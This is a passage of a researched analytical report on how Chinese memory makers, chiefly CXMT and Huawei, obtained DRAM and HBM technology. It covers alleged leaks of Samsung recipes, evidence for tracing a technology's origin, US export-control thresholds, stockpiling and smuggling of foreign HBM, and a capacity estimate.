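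On 31 August he proposed an amendment that would extend the crime of espionage to foreign companies and national core technologies, with a minimum sentence of ten years in prison, longer than any in the JoongAng Ilbo count. A week earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, Park Kyoon-taek of the Democratic Party had proposed maximum fines of 20 billion won for a company and 10 billion won for a person. The maximum for a person is more than three times what Jeon earned from CXMT in six years, so a fine could at least remove the profit.

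China objected mildly. Two days before the revised act took effect, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said all countries should protect companies' normal business activities and not discriminate against them.

Heavier penalties deter only people who expect to face a South Korean court. An engineer who plans to stay in China may not care whether the sentence is three years or ten, and one who is unsure about returning may decide not to come back and testify.

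Son Seung-woo, a professor at Seoul National University and an adviser to a law firm, and colleagues want courts to act sooner. They propose letting prosecutors who find evidence of an illegal leak ask a court, before any indictment, to provisionally ban copying, transferring or using the technology. Under their proposal, the court could also halt production of goods that rely on it. They want sentences to reflect the development time a competitor saved and the market share the owner lost.

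Such an order would have come too late for Samsung's 18 nm process. CXMT was already selling DRAM by 2019, years before investigators found the photographs of the recipe. A South Korean court also cannot stop a production line in Hefei. An order would have been more likely to work against Mujin, which is in South Korea and shipped its machines to CXMT after taking SK hynix's recipes. If investigators had learned of the theft in time, an order could have kept those machines in the country.

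Early orders also carry a risk, because a judge would be restricting a company before a trial had tested the evidence. Jinhua lost its suppliers in 2018 and was acquitted more than five years later. Son and colleagues call for rigorous court review before any ban, which is more protection than Jinhua had when the Commerce Department listed it.

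## How can an outsider tell which route was taken?

South Korean courts have shown how some technology left Samsung and SK hynix, but convicting a person doesn't establish whether a factory later used that technology in its products. To trace the technology in a particular chip, an outsider has to combine evidence from the chip itself, documents, people and dates. Much of that evidence would look the same whether the maker copied a process or developed it independently.

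### Why honest products look alike

Every HBM stack has to follow the JEDEC standard to work in a customer's product, so two memory makers will make similar products even if they never communicate. An outsider therefore can't tell from a matching interface which route a firm took.

The firms also buy machines from the same few toolmakers, whose engineers suggest starting settings to every customer. Two factories may use the same gas mixture because one supplier recommended it to both. Physics limits the choices further, since every DRAM capacitor has to hold enough charge for the circuits to detect, and many steps can only go in one order.

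Lawful reverse engineering accounts for other similarities. A firm may buy a Samsung chip, cut it open and aim for the same dimensions. CXMT's G3 cells are almost the same size as those in Samsung's 18 nm DRAM. But TechInsights had published Samsung's dimensions in 2017, so CXMT's engineers could have learned them without an informant.

The most telling similarities are in details of the manufacturing process that a finished chip does not reveal and that a maker could have handled in several equally good ways. Suppose Samsung once added a cleaning step to remove residue left by a machine it no longer uses, and never took the step out. A competitor with different machines would have no reason to include that step.

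### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Value for identifying the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teardown | The die's maker, dimensions and materials | How the maker learned the process | Low, unless a feature is unique |
| Patents | Dates, inventors and purchased rights | Whether an inventor brought the idea from elsewhere | Low to moderate |
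| Recipe comparison | Shared details that no product reveals | Whether the factory followed the document | High |
| Testimony | Plans and conversations | Whether the witness is honest and remembers correctly | Moderate, if other evidence supports it |
| Hiring records | Which skills arrived, and when | Whether confidential files came too | Low to moderate |
| Equipment orders | Which method a maker intends to use | Why it chose that method | Low to moderate |
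| Company filings | Sales, spending and declared projects | What "independent research" includes | Low |
| Unnamed sources | Events that nobody has announced | Motives, and whether reports share a source | Low |
| Speed of progress | That a firm had money, skill or help | Which of these it had | Low |

A laboratory can usually identify a chip's maker even when the product is sold under another company's name. Li reports in *CXMT advances to 16nm DRAM production, pushes 15nm development* that TechInsights opened a 32-gigabyte memory kit from the brand Gloway and found 16 CXMT dies. The laboratory could measure the dies' size and density, but it could not tell whether CXMT got an etching time from its own experiments or from someone else's notes.

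Teardowns are sometimes better at ruling out copying than at proving it. If a teardown finds the compact 4F² cell in the product CXMT has promised for the end of 2026, CXMT cannot have copied the cell from a chip on sale. According to The Korea Times' *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (2026), Samsung reportedly identified a working 4F² die in April, and industry observers expect Samsung to start production in 2028. SK hynix has given no date for mass production.

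CXMT could still have used leaked research, since both Korean firms have been developing vertical transistors, but a dated record of CXMT's own work makes this less likely. Tom's Hardware's *China's memory maker CXMT reportedly violates U.S. export rules* describes part of that record, a conference presentation of an 18 nm DRAM with gates wrapped around its transistors.

Patents add to such a record, because an outsider can check whether an inventor used to work for a competitor and how soon after the move the new employer filed. Patent citations are less useful, because they list earlier publications that the applicant or the examiner thought relevant, and a firm that has stolen an unpublished recipe has no publication to cite. The firm would normally keep the recipe out of its patents as well, although UMC and Jinhua allegedly put Micron's process information into theirs.

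Recipe comparisons can be much stronger evidence. In the Samsung case, Diep Anh (2025) reports in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* that CXMT's materials matched Samsung's by 98.2%, but does not explain who compared them or how. If the figure counts steps, about 604 of the 615 in CXMT's recipe were the same. That would be damning if those steps used the same temperatures, pressures and times, but less so if they only had the same names in the same order, because all makers of 18 nm DRAM deposit, pattern, etch and clean in broadly similar sequences.

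The looser meaning seems more likely, since prosecutors also say that CXMT adjusted the settings to suit its own machines. Investigators may instead have compared Samsung's document with a copy they found at CXMT, in which case the match would show that CXMT had the document, but not that its factory followed it. The significance of the 98.2% figure also depends on how closely Samsung's recipe matches SK hynix's for the same generation. It would be extraordinary if those two recipes agree on 60% of the steps, but not if they agree on 95%.

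Diep Anh writes that prosecutors used handwriting analysis to identify the man who copied the recipe. Investigators therefore presumably have his notes or pictures of them. The handwriting links the notes to him, but to link them to a chip, investigators would need to compare them with the instructions CXMT loaded into its machines.

Testimony is often the only evidence of what managers intended. Jeon's cooperation helped to shorten his sentence, so the parts of his account that are safest to rely on are those investigators can check in other ways, such as the large equipment order of 2018.

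Hiring records can show that a firm gained a skill, but seldom whether the new employees brought confidential documents. Two kinds of hiring by CXMT look much alike in such records. According to DIGITIMES, Kim, CXMT's former head of development, and his associates allegedly recruited 20 engineers from Samsung and its affiliates, at post-tax salaries of at least 500 million won. CXMT also hired Ping Er-xuan, its vice-president for assessing future technology, who had worked at Micron, SanDisk and Applied Materials. Wang and colleagues describe his move simply as individual mobility.

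How long the engineers stay is another clue. Industry officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that Chinese chipmakers pushed out many Korean engineers within three to four years, once the chipmakers had the technology and the factories (*Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT highlights tragedy*). A firm that depended on the engineers' judgement would have more reason to keep them, but one that had hired them lawfully to train local staff might also let them go after that time.

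Equipment orders could reveal more about HBM than about ordinary DRAM. A maker that uses MR-MUF needs moulding machines, while one that uses film needs more of the machines that heat and press dies one at a time. An outsider with a list of CXMT's purchases could therefore identify its stacking method before anyone opens a stack. Suppliers' accounts can also help. Xinfeng, a packaging and testing company next to or very near CXMT's plant, gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT, according to Wang and colleagues. Its sales are therefore nearly a direct record of what CXMT pays it.

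CXMT's filings are fairly reliable about its finances because the company is legally responsible for them. Wang and colleagues used them to estimate how little of CXMT's capacity goes to HBM. The filings are much less useful for determining where its technology came from, because the phrase "independent research" can cover so much.

Outsiders have to rely on unnamed sources for much of the rest, and reports based on them can differ widely. Fan and Li, in *South Korean press challenge CXMT's 80% DDR5 yield claims*, describe a Chinese website that put CXMT's DDR5 yield at 80% and a South Korean outlet that put it at 10% to 20%. Each figure made the industry of the country it came from look better. Neither is a sound basis for inferring how CXMT learned to make DDR5.

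### How much a match is worth

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the firm copied, divided by the probability of seeing it if the firm did not. Multiplying the earlier odds that the firm copied by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio near one barely changes the odds, however suspicious the evidence looks.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new DRAM maker copied its process, or odds of 1 to 4. The investigator then learns that the firm reached production in seven years. If 60% of firms that copied would manage this, and 40% of well-funded firms that didn't copy would too, the investigator multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 4, and the chance that the firm copied rises to only 27%.

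An investigator might instead have no information about the schedule but be able to compare six settings in the firm's recipe with a competitor's. Each setting has five possible values that work equally well, and all six match. A firm that worked alone would match each setting with a probability of 1/5. A firm that copied would change a few settings to suit its machines, so we can assume it would keep each one with a probability of 4/5. Each match is therefore four times as likely if the firm copied, and six matches are 4⁶, or 4,096, times as likely. This raises the chance that the firm copied from 20% to 99.9%, or odds of 1,024 to 1.

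This result depends on the settings being arbitrary. If a toolmaker recommends the same values to all its customers, a firm that worked alone might match each one with a probability of 0.7. The six matches then have a likelihood ratio of (0.8 / 0.7)⁶, or about 2.2, and the chance rises only to 36%. A defence lawyer would therefore want to know where each setting came from, and the toolmaker might be the best witness.

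The investigator also has to count the settings that differ. If each of 615 steps had one such arbitrary setting, a firm that worked alone would match about 123 of them by chance, so a prosecutor who showed a court only the six best matches would prove almost nothing.

Prosecutors say they found Samsung's comments in CXMT's recipe. No toolmaker would have recommended these comments, and they were not physically necessary. If the remaining trials confirm where they came from, they will be much better evidence of how CXMT acquired the technology than the date it started production.

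### Was production in 2023 too fast?

Prosecutors doubt that CXMT could have mass-produced 10-nanometre-class DRAM in 2023 without Samsung's process. At Kim's retrial, they argued that the stolen data was instrumental in China's chip development, according to The Straits Times. Kim's conviction does not settle whether they are right, because a court can decide that someone used a secret without deciding whether the product would have existed anyway.

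The date when CXMT began producing 10-nanometre-class DRAM is uncertain. According to Tom's Hardware, CXMT began shipping 17 nm DRAM, which belongs to that class, in volume in 2022. CXMT started production six or seven years after Park, the missing engineer, allegedly copied the recipe in September 2016. That is longer than the five years Samsung had spent developing the process, although Samsung began with working factories and many experienced engineers.

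CXMT's schedule also does not look especially fast compared with published estimates. Tom's Hardware estimates that developing a DRAM process takes three to five years, or about five for a newcomer. It says a stolen recipe could save years, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports that prosecutors believe CXMT shortened its timetable, but neither gives a figure for the time saved.

One can roughly estimate how much time CXMT saved by looking separately at the periods before and after its first product. CXMT began selling DDR4 in 2019, three years after it started up, which was about two years faster than a typical newcomer. It then took another three or four years to reach 18 nm, compared with the usual three to five, so it was somewhere between a year slower and two years faster in this period. In total, CXMT saved perhaps one to four years.

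The clearest saving came in the first three years, before the product that prosecutors find hard to explain. Samsung's recipe may account for part of that saving, but CXMT also had Qimonda's cell design and experienced engineers at the time. The estimate is crude because it assumes we know how a "typical newcomer" performs, when very few firms have entered the DRAM business in recent decades.

A saving of this size is consistent with how much the recipe left out, including the masks and design rules. CXMT reached mass production of 18 nm DRAM four or five years after the target date in the alleged Project Hefei plan. Either its planners badly underestimated the remaining work, or the company first used the recipe for the easier process behind the 2019 product.

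A proper test of the prosecutors' claim would compare CXMT with a newcomer that had as much money but no stolen recipe, though there is no good example. Fujian Jinhua, which still makes 25 nm DRAM, lost its American suppliers in 2018, and SwaySure, which has not finished its factory, was founded only in 2022. Their slow progress suggests that DRAM is hard for any newcomer, which supports the prosecutors a little. The case already includes photographs of the recipe, so CXMT's schedule does not add much to it.

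### CXMT's 18 nm DRAM

CXMT very probably made its 18 nm DRAM by combining stolen Samsung know-how with Qimonda's design and its own engineering. The percentages here are judgements, not calculations. There is about a 95% chance that the Samsung recipe contributed to CXMT's DRAM, because courts have found that people at CXMT used it. The chance that it contributed to G3, the 18 nm process, is closer to 85%, because the reported rulings do not connect the recipe to a particular product. There is a roughly even chance that CXMT could have reached the same point by 2023 without the recipe.

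Dated drafts of CXMT's recipe would be the best new evidence. If former Samsung engineers assembled the recipe from their combined memories, as most of the remaining defendants say, the drafts should show it developing gradually, with gaps and mistakes, whereas a copied recipe should be nearly complete when it first appears. Jeon's account that the recipe came together quickly after Park arrived suggests copying. If the drafts instead showed slow development and settings unlike Samsung's, the 95% estimate would have to fall considerably. If the 98.2% match covers numerical settings in the recipe CXMT used for production, little doubt would remain about G3.

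A trade case in the United States might reveal such documents, since CXMT itself would be the accused. Samsung Display brought such a case against BOE, a Chinese display maker, accusing it of obtaining secrets by hiring Samsung Display employees. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the US International Trade Commission found in a preliminary ruling in July 2025 that BOE had misappropriated the secrets, and the companies settled in November. Samsung Electronics has not announced a case against CXMT. A US tribunal would also have to establish the facts itself, though it could consider testimony from the Korean trials.

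### CXMT's HBM3E

CXMT probably makes the dies in its HBM3E with its own series of DRAM processes, which may still contain some of Samsung's recipe. It most likely worked out the stacking method itself, with help from experienced recruits, toolmakers and materials suppliers, but the probability of this is only about 65%. Most of the remaining 35% is for an undiscovered leak, and very little is for a secret licence.

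CXMT's low reported yield does little to distinguish between these explanations, and the problem may not be in the stacking. *HBM 기술 개발 현황과 기업 History* (2026), a South Korean equity research note, forecast low yields on the wafer for CXMT because HBM dies are larger than ordinary ones and must meet stricter requirements.

CXMT's apparent jump to HBM3E is not good evidence of outside help either, because there is an ordinary commercial explanation. According to the same note, published in July, CXMT probably skipped HBM3 because its Chinese customers would want something better by 2027.

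The lack of a court case over CXMT's stacking does not rule out a leak. Investigators found the photographs of Samsung's recipe six or seven years after Park allegedly copied it. CXMT reportedly began developing HBM3E in 2024, so a similar leak might not come to light until 2030 or 2031.

Once an outside laboratory can get a finished stack, it could cut a cross-section to see how CXMT joined the dies and what the underfill contains. If the underfill closely resembled SK hynix's, investigators could ask the supplier whether it had sold CXMT a standard product or reproduced a confidential one. An indictment that listed matching stacking settings would count heavily against independent development, and so would a CXMT server that held SK hynix's records of failed experiments. Records of CXMT's own failures would support independent development, because a firm with a working recipe has little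 reason to spend months making mistakes the recipe would have prevented.

### Huawei's own HBM

Huawei probably designed the memory it calls its own. Its large chip-design business and its public descriptions of two types of HBM for its processors justify about 80% confidence. There is much less evidence about who makes the dies and stacks them. CXMT is the most likely candidate, but the probability is no more than about 40%, since it reportedly had supplies for only a sample run of HBM3 in the year Huawei launched its card. Without knowing the manufacturer, an outsider cannot sensibly judge whether the manufacturing process was developed independently, licensed or based on leaked know-how.

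South Korean courts have convicted one SK hynix employee who left for Huawei and another who applied to Huawei's chip-design unit. These convictions do not show which route Huawei took, because no published account traces the files in either case to a Huawei product.

This product may be the easiest of the three to learn more about. Huawei launched the Atlas 350 in March 2026, so a laboratory that obtained one card could open its memory and compare the dies with known ones. A CXMT die made on the G4 process would be fairly easy to recognise from the line spacings TechInsights measured. If the dies came from Samsung or SK hynix, Huawei would be relying on purchased DRAM for its "own" memory, and only the design and perhaps the stacking would be Chinese. If they matched no known maker's dies, another Chinese firm would probably be producing DRAM for HBM without having announced it.

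## What do the export controls cover, and how does foreign memory still reach China?

The United States requires licences for exports to China of finished high-bandwidth memory (HBM), many of the machines used to make it, and some technical help. It also applies several of these rules to goods made in other countries, on the grounds that their makers rely on American machines or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and has changed the technical limits more than once, so thresholds in older articles may no longer apply.

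### Which DRAM counts as advanced

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted supplies to Chinese factories that made DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, and restricted Americans from supporting production there. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) replaced the half-pitch test with tests based on two other measurements. Six weeks later, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) changed the limits in both tests and added a third test. A chip that meets any one of the three tests counts as advanced.

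| Test | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch | 18 nm or less | Dropped | Dropped |
| Area of a memory cell | None | Below 0.0019 µm² | Below 0.0026 µm² |
| Memory density | None | Above 0.288 Gb/mm² | Above 0.20 Gb/mm² |
| Through-silicon vias per die | None | None | More than 3,000 |

The bureau dropped the half-pitch because a factory could store more data in the same area without printing finer lines. It could use a more compact cell, such as the 4F² cell that CXMT plans to sell, or stack dies, as in HBM.

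The December limits came from an industry roadmap, which the bureau later called a theoretical model. The roadmap gives a cell area of 0.00194 square micrometres for an 18 nm half-pitch, which is the area of an ideal 6F² cell in which every line is 18 nm wide (6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres). Real chips have larger cells because only their tightest lines are that narrow. Samsung's 18 nm cell measures 0.0026 square micrometres, the same as the January limit.

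The December mistake left out CXMT's best measured process, G4, which the old half-pitch rule had covered. TechInsights measured G4's cells at 0.0020 square micrometres, slightly too large for the December limit, and G4's density of 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre was too low. The January limits cover G4 comfortably, and they also cover the older G3, whose cells measure 0.0025 square micrometres. The bureau acknowledged that its correction would bring in DRAM factories that the December definition had missed.

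The density test divides the capacity of a whole stack by its footprint, so four layers of old DRAM with 0.1 gigabits per square millimetre each would come to 0.4, twice the limit. But a factory might make only the dies and send them elsewhere for stacking. The via test probably addresses this case, since a maker that follows SK hynix's method puts the vias in the die before it leaves the wafer line.

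Press reports put CXMT's HBM dies at about 3,000 vias each, and a die meets the via test only if it has more than 3,000. This match is poor evidence that CXMT chose the number to avoid the rule. The company reportedly makes its HBM3 dies on G4, which already counts as advanced because of its cell area, so keeping within the via limit would gain it nothing. A count in the low thousands is also unsurprising in a memory that needs 1,024 data lines as well as connections for power and commands. The bureau may have picked its limit with existing products in mind.

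### Machines for making memory

The December 2024 package added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024). Some of the equipment is specifically for stacked memory.

One entry covers machines that etch the holes for through-silicon vias. A machine needs a licence under this entry if it removes more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute, keeps the depth even to within 2% across the wafer, and can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. At the minimum speed, a hole 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep would take about seven minutes. A slower machine would not need a licence under this entry, but it would process fewer wafers. The bureau chose these figures because high-volume production depends on them. Another entry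 covers machines that etch the back of the wafer until the vias show and use sensors to stop at the right depth.

The controls also cover machines for making the DRAM itself. These include certain tools for etching holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, and CXMT's G5 capacitors have a ratio of about 45. They also cover machines that clean single wafers with supercritical carbon dioxide. Mujin obtained drawings of such a machine, and a stolen design can be worth more to a Chinese buyer when the machine is hard to import.

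In lithography, the rules cover EUV machines and also immersion machines, which use 193-nanometre light, if they can align each pattern with the previous one to within 1.5 nanometres. A separate entry covers immersion machines that align to between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, and parts that would raise the number of wafers such a machine processes per hour by more than 1%.

Much of this equipment comes from Japan and the Netherlands. American rules can apply to a foreign machine if it contains a chip made with American tools, and the bureau presumes that nearly all chips are made with them. But it exempts many shipments from countries that can run their own controls. Japan added immersion lithography and other advanced equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands added immersion lithography machines to its list in September 2024.

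In January 2025 the bureau extended another rule on foreign machines to any Chinese factory that makes advanced DRAM, if the seller knows the machine is going there. The rule had previously covered only certain companies on the Entity List. If a factory is connected to a building that makes advanced chips, the seller must treat the two as a single site unless it can show otherwise. This makes it hard for a firm like CXMT, which makes several generations of DRAM, to import tools for an old production line and then move them to a new one in a connected building.

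### Testing a stack of HBM

For finished memory, the bureau bases its limit on bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. HBM needs a licence for China if its density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The bureau chose density over plain bandwidth so that a processor designer could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks.

Micron's *A perspective shift from computation to cognition* gives the bandwidth of an HBM3E stack as more than 1,200 gigabytes a second. If the stack measures 11 by 11 millimetres, or 121 square millimetres, its bandwidth density is about 9.9 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, almost five times the limit. A stack with that bandwidth would need an area of at least 600 square millimetres to fall outside the control.

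The table repeats this calculation for the other generations, using the bandwidths that Ma and Patterson give. It also shows the area a stack would need to qualify for a licence exception, which is open only to HBM with a density below 3.3.

| Generation | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Controlled if smaller than | Exception only if larger than |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 154 mm² | 93 mm² |
| HBM2E | 461 | 231 mm² | 140 mm² |
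| HBM3 | 819 | 410 mm² | 248 mm² |
| HBM3E | 1,200 | 600 mm² | 364 mm² |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 1,024 mm² | 621 mm² |

At 121 square millimetres, all five generations would need a licence, and only HBM2 could qualify for the exception. The bureau said in December 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit of 2. Ordinary memory is far below it. A phone memory package with 64 data lines at 10.7 gigabits a second delivers about 85 gigabytes a second, so it would need a licence under this test only if it were smaller than 43 square millimetres. Chinese designers can therefore import such memory for less demanding AI chips. Tom's Hardware gives the example of Axera, whose AX8860P runs trained models with LPDDR5X.

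The rule covers any stacked DRAM above the limit, whether or not it follows the JEDEC standard, so a maker can't avoid the rule by changing the interface. It does not cover HBM already mounted beside a processor. The bureau instead applies its processor limits to the combined product, so companies can legally ship HBM to China with a processor that falls below those limits. A buyer could in principle remove and reuse the memory, but would risk damaging the thin dies.

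### Who can still buy foreign HBM

The bureau normally refuses licences for HBM sales to Chinese-owned buyers, so for them the rule is close to what Tom's Hardware calls it, a ban on sales by Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to China. The bureau normally grants a licence when the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent are outside China and other countries under US arms embargoes, even if the HBM is going to the buyer's plant in China. A Chinese company can't avoid the refusal by buying through an overseas subsidiary, because HBM sent to Chinese-owned firms in other countries also needs a licence.

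Samsung and SK hynix make their HBM in South Korea, but the US claims authority over it. Under a foreign direct product rule, American export controls apply to a foreign product made directly with certain American technology, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. A South Korean seller that violates the rule can face American penalties even if the goods never pass through the United States.

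The exception for slower HBM is designed for companies that send memory to China only for packaging. The seller must be based in the United States or certain allied countries, the designer of the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site. Distributors can't take part, because the bureau fears they would divert the memory.

If a packaging company from outside the permitted countries does the work, it must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the stacks inside them. A difference of more than 1% from the number shipped is a warning sign that the seller must investigate before sending more. If the seller can't explain the difference within 60 days, it must report it to the bureau.

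Some non-Chinese firms could also use a temporary general licence to send HBM to China for manufacturing, mainly if the finished products would be used outside China. When the bureau created the licence, it set an end date of 31 December 2026.

### Controls on know-how

Export rules define "technology" as information needed to develop or produce a controlled item. Sending China the technology for making controlled HBM requires a licence, as does sending the HBM stacks themselves. An American company that emails bonding settings to a Chinese HBM maker without a licence can therefore be making an illegal export, even though no goods cross a border.

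This gives the United States less control over Korean know-how than over Korean stacks. Process notes that a South Korean engineer wrote in South Korea, without using American technology, generally fall under South Korean law. The notes from the engineer who allegedly copied Samsung's recipe by hand would be an example. American rules also can't easily stop someone in Hefei from using skills they already have.

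The export controls do cover a person's skill if that person is American. Under the rule on "US persons", citizens, permanent residents and American companies need a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips in China. They may need one even if every machine and document is foreign. The January 2025 definition extended this restriction to more DRAM factories, and firms had to comply by 31 January. American toolmakers began to withdraw their staff from CXMT about two weeks later. The timing suggests that the new definition was a cause, although TrendForce referred only to new US rules.

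Without those engineers' maintenance, machines that CXMT already owns can also gradually become less useful. The bureau tells suppliers to investigate before servicing equipment if they don't know whether it reached the customer legally, or if someone has altered it for more advanced work. They must also investigate a new customer if its senior engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, which is one of the few ways the rules apply to a team as well as a product.

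The bureau has similar control, through software licences, over programs and machines that a company already has. A key that unlocks or renews controlled software needs the same permission as the software itself. If a company is added to the Entity List after buying a design program, the supplier may need a government licence to renew the company's access. A perpetual copy that needs no new key would keep working.

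### The firms on US lists

In addition to the rules on products and factories, the Entity List restricts particular companies. Morgan Lewis counts 140 additions to the list in December 2024. Nine of the new companies and seven already listed received a special designation that extends American control over the foreign-made chip equipment they buy.

| Firm | Entity List history | DRAM under the cell-area test |
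|---|---|---|
| CXMT | Not among the additions of December 2024 | G3 and later processes count as advanced |
| YMTC | Added in December 2022 | No published measurement of its test product |
| Huawei | Added in May 2019 | Has no memory factory |
| SwaySure | Added in December 2024 | Planned 28 nm process would not count |
| XMC | Unclear | Has no DRAM of its own |
| Fujian Jinhua | Added in October 2018 | 25 nm process does not count |

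These dates show when the restrictions began. The Commerce Department changes its list often, so a company's status may have changed by late 2026. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it links to the Chinese military, and added CXMT to it in January 2025. That list mainly concerns military contracts and doesn't by itself require an export licence.

The Entity List is only a partial guide to which Chinese memory makers face restrictions. CXMT was the most important company left off it in December 2024, but the January definition still restricts supplies to its newer factories. Listing CXMT would mainly extend the restrictions to its older production lines and its purchases of less advanced goods. Jinhua and SwaySure, however, are cut off from American suppliers because they are on the list, as their processes are too coarse to count as advanced by cell area.

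If XMC itself is not listed, its separation from YMTC in July 2026 might make it easier to supply. But a careful toolmaker would still have to ask whether the two firms share managers or leading engineers, and whether a machine ordered by XMC would end up at YMTC.

Samsung and SK hynix run some of their largest memory plants in China and have had easier terms. From 2023 they held a standing authorisation to bring in American equipment. The US government ended it on 31 December 2025 and gave them annual approvals for 2026 instead, so they can keep their Chinese factories running but depend on a new decision each year. The authorisations apply only to their own plants and don't allow them to pass the machines or technology to CXMT.

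### Stocks from before the ban

When it introduced the HBM control, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that China's own AI processors relied on imported HBM. Chinese firms had expected the restriction, and Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM. The bureau announced the rule on 2 December but did not require sellers to comply with the HBM limits until 31 December, which left four more weeks for deliveries.

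Teardowns have confirmed that Huawei used foreign memory. In 2025 TechInsights found HBM2E from Samsung and SK hynix in samples of the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's leading AI processor. This is weak evidence of how Huawei got the memory, which could have been bought legally in 2024 or smuggled in 2025. A production date on the dies would help, because a die made after December 2024 can't have come from stock bought in 2024.

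How long a stockpile of HBM lasts depends on how many stacks each processor needs. A million stacks would be enough for 125,000 processors with eight each, or 250,000 with four. The memory also becomes outdated, even if it still works. A firm that stockpiled HBM2E in 2024 can't use it in a 2027 processor that needs HBM3E.

Huawei reportedly still plans to use Samsung and SK hynix memory in its Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027. If the report is right, Huawei either bought enough suitable memory before the controls took effect or has found a way to obtain it since.

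### Unofficial purchases

The Reuters report in The Standard on purchases of HBM through unofficial channels doesn't name any sellers or estimate the quantity. Prices can be several times higher, which suggests that the controls are making HBM scarce in China, but that could be true whether the amount smuggled in is small or fairly large but still short of demand.

All of that memory must originally come from very few factories. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of worldwide HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures in the same report (the shares total 101% because of rounding). Three manufacturers should be easier to watch than thousands, but they don't necessarily know what happens after a customer resells a stack. This is why the licence exception bars distributors and requires a count.

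High prices for smuggled HBM can also make a poor Chinese product worth selling. At a yield of 25%, CXMT needs about 2.8 times as many dies for each good eight-layer stack as a maker with SK hynix's reported 70%. If smuggled HBM costs three times the normal price, CXMT could waste most of its dies and still compete on price, assuming its other costs were similar. The comparison is rough, because SK hynix's normal price includes a profit and CXMT's memory is reportedly slower.

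### What a finished stack can teach

Foreign HBM lets Huawei and Cambricon build processors they otherwise couldn't. Their designers learn to use the interface, and their packaging contractors learn to mount a stack on an interposer without breaking it. This experience will still be useful if the two companies later switch to CXMT's memory.

Getting foreign memory stacks helps a firm much less if it wants to make them itself. CXMT needs only one or two samples for a teardown, and it could get them from a processor already on sale. It could not learn the process settings from another hundred thousand stacks. It has to learn those from its own production runs or from someone who already knows them.

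Imported stacks also run out, because packaging companies need a new one for each processor. But a Chinese maker that learns to raise its yield from 25% to 50% gets twice as many good stacks from every later batch of the same size.

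## What do the routes imply for export controls?

Export controls work best on things a buyer has to keep buying, such as HBM stacks, machine parts and chemicals. They work less well on process recipes and patent licences, which a buyer has to obtain only once.

### Matching measures to routes

| What the Chinese firm needs | Measure that could affect it | What the measure can still stop | What it comes too late for |
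|---|---|---|---|
| Finished foreign HBM | Ban on HBM sales | New stacks, especially newer generations | Stacks bought before the ban |
| Its own process | Controls on machines, parts and servicing | Some new factories, and repairs to old ones | Machines already installed |
| Other firms' know-how | Trade-secret law, limits on technical support | Leaks of stacking methods | Samsung's 18 nm recipe |
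| Patents | Almost none | Future sales of patents | The Polaris and Rambus agreements |

The ban on finished HBM is the most direct of these measures, but it did not take effect until a month after the US government announced it. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that China had stockpiled 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million of those in the month before the ban took effect, so more than half of the stockpile may have arrived after the announcement.

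Controls on machines can slow a firm's own development only where it still has machines to buy. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT's planned factories could double its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month. New controls come too late for the capacity CXMT already has. They may also come too late for some of the planned capacity, because CXMT was due to start installing machines in its Shanghai factory in the second half of 2026.

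A government that wanted to slow HBM in particular would look at machines for etching vias, thinning wafers and bonding dies, and at materials such as moulding compound, though lithography gets most of the attention. Materials run out, so a control on them also affects a factory that already has all its machines.

Samsung's recipe for making memory chips left the company in 2016, and CXMT's engineers already know it, so a new law can't keep it from them. But no court is known to have found that a Chinese firm obtained a foreign method for stacking memory, so there is probably still stacking know-how to protect. Trade-secret law covers only theft, while limits on technical support also cover lawful help, such as a visit from a toolmaker's engineer who knows why a joint keeps cracking.

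Export controls can do very little about patents, because anyone can read them and the known licences to CXMT are years old.

### How many processors could CXMT supply?

The number of AI processors that CXMT's HBM could equip in a year is

*N* = 12 × *W* × *D* × *d* × *s* / (*L* × *P*)

The table lists each symbol with its meaning and value. Three of the values are assumptions because CXMT has not published the real ones.

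| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *W*, wafers a month for HBM | 5,000 or 30,000 | Wang and colleagues' estimate for the end of 2025; planned capacity of the Shanghai packaging plant, if its units are wafers |
| *D*, dies per wafer | 500 | Assumption, for a die of 11 by 11 millimetres |
| *d*, die yield | 70% | Assumption |
| *s*, stack yield | 25% to 70% | Reported yields of CXMT and SK hynix |
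| *L*, DRAM dies per stack | 8 | Assumption |
| *P*, stacks per processor | 8 | Huawei's Ascend 910C, as SemiAnalysis's figures imply |

A wafer with these inputs yields 350 good dies, enough to attempt about 44 stacks. At a stack yield of 25%, 11 stacks work, enough for one processor with three left over. At 70%, about 31 work, enough for nearly four processors.

| Wafers a month | Stack yield | Good stacks a year | Processors a year |
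|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25% | 0.66 million | 82,000 |
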